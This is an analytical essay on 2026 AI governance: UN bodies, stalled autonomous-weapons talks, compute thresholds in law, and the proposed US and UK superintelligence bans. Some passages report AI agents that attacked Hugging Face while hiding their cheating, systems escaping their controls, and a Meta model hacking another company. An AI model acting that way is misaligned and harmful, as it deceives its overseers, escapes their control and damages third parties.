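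Poorer states also want access to AI. When the General Assembly voted on the panel, Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, called for frameworks that guarantee them "fair inclusion" in shaping AI governance. Guterres has proposed a global fund to help countries develop and test AI, and a UN-supported network already has 27 training and research centres, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the summit that AI needed to spread faster, especially in the global South.

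This makes it risky to count developing countries as supporters of strict limits. A government that voted for the UN panel because it wants cheap computing and a say in the rules might oppose a treaty that freezes AI before its hospitals have any. But it might support a treaty that, like the MIRI draft, let it keep using existing models. Kratsios's offer of American technology appeals to the same wish for access but doesn't include a vote on the rules.

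### What happened when states tried to ban autonomous weapons

Two days before Bridgetown, governments ended talks on a much older AI issue, lethal autonomous weapons, without reaching agreement. These weapons can select and attack targets without a person's approval. States have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. In 2025 Guterres asked states to conclude a binding ban by the end of 2026.

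Most states seemed willing to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. In October 2026, 163 states supported a General Assembly committee's resolution calling for such negotiations, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries then proposed starting them at the convention's review conference in Geneva.

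But the convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Russia held up formal sessions for much of the week by objecting to observers, including the EU, and delegates had to work informally. According to Notizie.it's *Armi autonome letali* (2026), they agreed early on 21 November to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an instrument, a word used because some countries would not accept "negotiation". Experts will recommend whether the instrument should be binding, and governments will consider the result in 2028.

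More countries resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons in the negotiations than the votes suggest. "Some people are hiding behind Russia", a Brazilian diplomat said. Two EU diplomats named the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel as also resisting binding rules. The United States had wanted the next stage to last five years, according to HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*. France suggested a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions. When one country is certain to object, others can keep quiet and avoid the blame, so the public record of a consensus body understates the opposition. It can also understate support. Nearly 100 countries pressed for binding rules, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), but the final text doesn't mention such rules.

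The understanding between Trump and Xi seems at odds with other US actions around the same time. Bessent announced on 20 November that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions. American diplomats in Geneva were then resisting a commitment to put that principle into binding law, and seven weeks earlier the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. All three positions are compatible if the United States accepts human control as its own policy but won't let anyone else define or check it.

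Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result of the UN talks on killer robots a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, told reporters that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

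Autonomous weapons are an imperfect comparison for superintelligence because armies already use weapons with some autonomy and would have to give up something they have, whereas nobody has a superintelligence. Far fewer countries could build a superintelligence, so an agreement could start with a handful of members instead of 128. This would remove most of the potential vetoes, but the two most important would remain, as in the MIRI draft.

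Supporters of a weapons treaty could try to avoid the veto by negotiating in a forum that decides by majority vote. With the support of 163 states, they would probably get a stronger text, but the countries that resisted in Geneva would be free not to sign it. An AI treaty negotiated that way could bind most of the world but not the two countries whose companies are closest to building superintelligence.

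## How far the proposals shaped later policy

None of the proposals has fully succeeded, but they may have influenced smaller outcomes, such as the topics of UN discussions, the thresholds set in laws or the bans proposed in bills. Campaigners and companies both tend to take credit for such results, so their claims need checking.

Four questions help determine whether a proposal shaped a later policy. Does the policy text cite the proposal or reuse its wording? Do the people responsible for the text acknowledge the proposal? Does the timing fit? Could another cause explain the outcome equally well?

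Timing can rule out a proposal's influence on a law but cannot establish it, because many other things also happened before the law. Shared wording is better evidence, though two texts may both have copied a third. Acknowledgements can be misleading, since politicians often cite scientists to support positions they already held. The hardest problem is ruling out other causes. The launch of ChatGPT, for example, prompted both the 2023 proposals and some of the rules that followed, so the two could resemble each other without any direct influence.

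A case that meets all four criteria is strong evidence of influence. A case with clear links but another plausible cause is moderate evidence, and a case with little more than timing and a general resemblance is weak evidence.

### The watchdog idea at the United Nations

On 12 June 2023, three weeks after OpenAI's post, Guterres told reporters that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. He also said the alarm about generative AI was loudest among the developers who had designed it. This comes close to acknowledging OpenAI, though he was referring to a wider group of scientists and executives, who had compared the risk to nuclear war two weeks earlier.

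Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Anka Reuel had called for an agency in *The Economist* that April, before OpenAI did. Given the timing, OpenAI could have influenced Guterres, but he could also have taken the idea from others.

In October 2023 Guterres appointed an advisory body of 39 experts on AI. One was Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, which gave OpenAI a direct way to put its views to the group. But Guterres had announced in his 2020 *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* that he planned to create such a body, so OpenAI's 2023 blog post can't be why he created it.

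The advisory body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), discussed an international AI agency but did not recommend creating one at that stage. The body's members wrote that states might need to consider a stronger institution, with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. They did not specify how serious the risks would have to be, so supporters of a watchdog could argue that the attack on Hugging Face met the condition, and opponents could argue that it did not.

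The body instead recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a fund and a training network for poorer countries, a data framework, and a small AI office at the UN. States agreed to the panel and the dialogue the same month, but neither can inspect a data centre. The panel resembles the climate panel more than the IAEA, and France and Canada had proposed a climate-style panel for AI in 2018.

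There is moderate evidence that OpenAI's post affected what Guterres was willing to discuss, but only weak evidence that it affected what the UN built. The nuclear comparison has lasted much better than the 2023 design. Norway's prime minister used the comparison again in September 2026 for an institution that governments have agreed only to explore.

### How compute thresholds entered law

Compute thresholds have advanced further into policy than any other part of the proposals. All the measures in the table use a count of training operations to decide which AI systems they cover, and two are in force.

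| Measure | Training compute | What follows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Above 10²⁶ | Developers report their training plans and safety test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Above 10²⁵ | Developers assess and reduce severe risks, and report serious incidents | In force |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Above 10²⁶ | Developers publish information about new models; the largest also publish a safety framework | In force |
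| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Above 10²⁶ | Developers submit models for federal testing before release | A bill |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | 10²⁵ or more | Development stops until a new department has rules in place | A bill |

Researchers had suggested this kind of rule shortly before governments adopted it. *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023 by Markus Anderljung and co-authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave 10²⁶ operations as an example of a possible threshold. President Biden's order used the same number three months later. The paper likely influenced the order, given the timing and the matching number, although 10²⁶ was also an obvious round number just above the computation used to train the largest models of the day.

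Later American texts appear to have borrowed wording from earlier ones. Biden's order used the phrase "integer or floating-point operations", which also covers whole-number arithmetic. The same phrase is in the Risk Evaluation Act, according to the bill-tracking site CongressDocket, and in the House version of the ban, as described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The EU's law mentions only floating-point operations. The drafters of the ban seem to have combined the American wording with the European number, 10²⁵, though they could have arrived at that number independently.

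Governments also had a precedent from outside AI safety. The US government had used measures of computing performance to control exports of powerful computers since the Cold War, and it applied similar measures to AI chips in 2022. Officials familiar with these controls would have found it natural to regulate training runs by the amount of computation they used.

There is therefore strong evidence that research on compute shaped these rules, but weak evidence that any single proposal did. The evidence is especially weak for the numerical limits in the treaty drafts. Miotti and the MIRI team both set their ceiling at 10²⁴, and every measure in the table starts at least ten times higher. DeepSeek-R1, at an estimated 4 × 10²⁴, would exceed that ceiling but fall below all five thresholds in the table.

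The consequences of crossing the threshold also differ so much that the shared unit can give a false impression of agreement. Governments have adopted a way of deciding whom to regulate, but they haven't agreed on what to require of those developers. A developer who crosses the threshold in California has to publish documents, while one who crossed it under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would have to stop work.

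The two proposals also differ on who should update the compute threshold. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, delays in Congress could leave dangerous models outside the testing programme. The ban would let the new department's secretary adjust the threshold every year, which is quicker but gives one official a great deal of power over the industry.

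### A British bill and the campaign behind it

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the House of Commons to ban superintelligence. ControlAI supported the bill, and dozens of parliamentarians backed it that week.

The link to earlier proposals is unusually easy to trace here because it runs through one person, Andrea Miotti. He wrote a treaty draft in 2023 and founded ControlAI, which then took the case for prohibition to parliamentarians. By December 2025, well before the incidents of summer 2026, more than 100 British parliamentarians had joined the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The incidents may have made a ban more attractive to some of them, but they did not start the campaign.

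This is strong evidence that campaigners for prohibition influenced what some British politicians proposed, but it is not evidence that they influenced British policy. Bills from individual MPs seldom become law unless the government gives them time in Parliament.

### What the American ban would do

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, called the bill "forthcoming" at that point. Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day.

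Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence changed between their summary of 3 September and the press release of 23 September. The summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That would have covered AGI as most people understand it, and a prosecutor might have argued that it covered some systems already on sale. The press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires the system to exceed human performance "across most domains". A system also counts if it could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

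The bill's ban on superintelligence would be permanent and, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, would cover building, acquiring and distributing it. The bill would also ban AI with what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

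Some existing AI agents may already meet the deception criterion on that list. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions. If that counts as a capacity to deceive humans, the ban on precursors could apply to systems that companies have already built, and it might then matter more in practice than the ban on superintelligence itself.

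The bill would also pause all work on advanced AI, meaning systems at or above the 10²⁵ threshold. As The Standard describes the House version, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system during the pause, or deploy one that was not yet released. Read literally, this would stop a company from retraining a model to fix a safety flaw.

The pause would end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had made its safety rules. This condition is easier to verify than the exit conditions in Finke's study of treaties, but it measures the readiness of a government office, not the safety of AI. A president who disliked regulation could end the pause by quickly appointing lenient officials, while senators who wanted it to continue could hold up the appointments.

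After that, companies would submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and need its approval before releasing one. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet or disabled. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution and the loss of the company's charter.

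These penalties would apply only within the United States. Internationally, the bill would make it American policy to seek agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies and use tools such as export controls. The new department would work on this with the State Department. The government would have to pursue such agreements, but the bill has no rules on who would inspect whom. The domestic ban and pause would also begin without waiting for China. If MIRI's estimate of a six-month American lead is right, a long pause would soon depend on negotiations whose success the bill can't guarantee.

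### Where the American ban came from

Compared side by side, the bill has something from each of the two earlier texts.

| | October 2025 statement | MIRI treaty draft | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that outperforms all humans at most, or essentially all, cognitive tasks | AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | AI that exceeds human performance in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
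| When the ban ends | After scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | No set end | Never |
| Other countries | Not mentioned | Inspections run jointly by the United States and China | The United States seeks agreements |

The second half of the bill's definition is close to MIRI's. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), it covers systems that could "plan and execute" humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Defining a technology by its ability to destroy humanity is unusual enough that the drafters seem unlikely to have come up with it independently, though they may have got the idea from someone other than MIRI.

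Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, a month before the October statement on superintelligence. The bill already defined "artificial superintelligence" in terms of long autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance, so the statement did not introduce the term to Congress.

The best evidence that the statement mattered to Sanders is a bill he introduced earlier, on 25 March (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would have halted construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Its opening cites the October statement and the 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause. Sanders announced the bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* quoted the letter's demand that governments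 "institute a moratorium" if companies would not pause.

The announcement also quoted the executives. Demis Hassabis had said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. In February Dario Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Both men's support depended on what others did, but the September bill's domestic pause has no such condition. Sanders fairly cited their remarks as evidence of danger, but they had not endorsed his remedy.

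The September bill also drops both of the October statement's conditions for ending a prohibition, which were that scientists agree on safety and that the public approves. Sanders and Casar thus went further than many of the signatories might accept, including Bengio, who eventually wants to advance towards superintelligence.

There is moderate evidence that the proposals influenced later policy. Sanders cited the statement six months before he proposed the ban, and part of the definition resembles the treaty draft. But the summer's incidents could also explain why he proposed it in September.

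### Supporters, critics and the midterm elections

The Los Angeles Times reported that some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly and objected to "playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, considered an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome on the present course. Endorsing the bill goes further than signing the July letter, which asked only for tools for slowing down.

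Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the bill's sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had supported strong action on 2 September, when he called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, asked for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Both would put more effort into international negotiation, which the bill leaves to diplomats.

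Casar acknowledged that people in the tech industry and elsewhere objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Other critics worry about competitiveness. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models, which is nearly the opposite of what the bill would require.

The bills went to committee, the House version to Oversight and Government Reform and the Senate version to Commerce, Science, and Transportation. In September the Los Angeles Times wrote that they were unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

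Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original sponsor of the House bill, responded by asking her party to put a pause, regulation and a ban at the top of its agenda "on day 1".

The result helps the sponsors less than her post implies. Unpassed bills lapse when the old Congress ends in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce this one. Democratic committee chairs could then give it hearings, which would be a real change. But Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. The sponsors would also have to persuade Democrats outside the party's progressive wing. The new majority could more easily pass something like the Hawley–Blumenthal testing requirement, which already has a Republican sponsor, though Trump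 could veto that too.

The elections are also weak evidence that voters want a ban. Landes reports that local ballots included about 45 measures on data centres and that about 33 restrictive ones passed. Voters were mainly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so a vote to restrict data centres does not imply a position on superintelligence.

### The word "superintelligence" in official use

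On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Almost none of the evidence supports treating this order as the proposals' greatest success, although it would look that way in a keyword search.

Trump wanted the new name because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Before settling on it, he asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'* reports that more than 50,000 people responded and 65% preferred "super intelligence". The order praises the technology's "limitless opportunities", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. Trump is using as a compliment a word that people who want international oversight use to identify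 a danger.

He also used the word "superintelligence", as the proposals had, while rejecting their policy. At the UN General Assembly a week earlier, he had repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The timing and the shared word are consistent with influence from the proposals, but he used the word with a different meaning, and nobody involved credits them. Companies and campaigners had talked publicly about superintelligence for years, which may have made the word familiar to him. If so, they influenced his vocabulary but did not bring about limits on any AI system.

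The change has already caused confusion. When Casar presented the ban on 23 September, he warned that superintelligence could kill countless people and complained that Trump "says he wants to encourage it". Trump had been using "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. He may well want to encourage systems that would fall under the ban, but his remarks don't show that he does.

Congress could make the confusion worse. According to MeriTalk, the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of "SI" and assess whether it should replace the definition of AI in existing law. If Congress made that replacement, "superintelligence" in one statute could cover even a film recommendation program, while another statute could impose prison sentences for offences involving "artificial superintelligence". Lawyers could tell the terms apart by reading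 the definitions, but voters and foreign diplomats might confuse them.

### Incidents, elections and money

The AI incidents of 2026 are the strongest alternative explanation for the proposed American ban. Sanders's office said the bill was necessary because AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped their controls or entered other organisations' computer systems. One of Meta's models had hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access. In September, ten House members from both parties also cited escaped agents when they asked their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

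The dates help separate some of these causes. Sanders proposed his data centre moratorium in March, before the July disclosures, so the incidents did not start his interest in stopping AI development. He announced the ban on 3 September, five days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and nine days before Amodei called for slower development. Neither event can have prompted the bill, though both may have drawn attention to it.

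The incidents also explain the timing of the bill better than its contents. Sanders might have waited longer if they hadn't happened, but the natural response to an AI agent escaping from a test is to require better containment, stricter testing or compensation for the victims. A permanent ban on systems that nobody has built depends on a further argument about where the technology is heading, which campaigners and researchers had been making for years. Without the earlier proposals, Sanders would probably have introduced a different bill.

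The effect of rapid progress in AI is harder to separate from that of the proposals because legislators and proposal writers were reacting to the same news. The sponsors' press release mentions models that can create new viruses and automate the research needed to build smarter AI. Both groups could have drawn their own conclusions from those developments.

Electoral politics played some part. Possible 2028 presidential candidates were hurrying to publish AI plans that September. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced one the day before Sanders introduced his bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California had signed an order on independent oversight a week earlier, according to Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Sanders has long campaigned against concentrated wealth, and his press releases call the leaders of AI companies "AI oligarchs".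 In June he had proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. He might have acted against the industry even if no one had drafted a treaty.

But elections better explain why politicians wanted an AI policy than why they chose a particular one. Moore, Newsom and Sanders all had an audience to please, yet only Sanders proposed banning superintelligence.

Campaign money probably had more effect on what failed to pass. The industry-friendly group Leading the Future, for example, campaigned against the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Other politicians may have noticed and kept quiet, an effect that would not show in the text of any bill. Groups such as ControlAI instead pay for the briefings and drafting help through which proposals reach legislators, so their spending is part of how the proposals influenced policy rather than a rival explanation for that policy.
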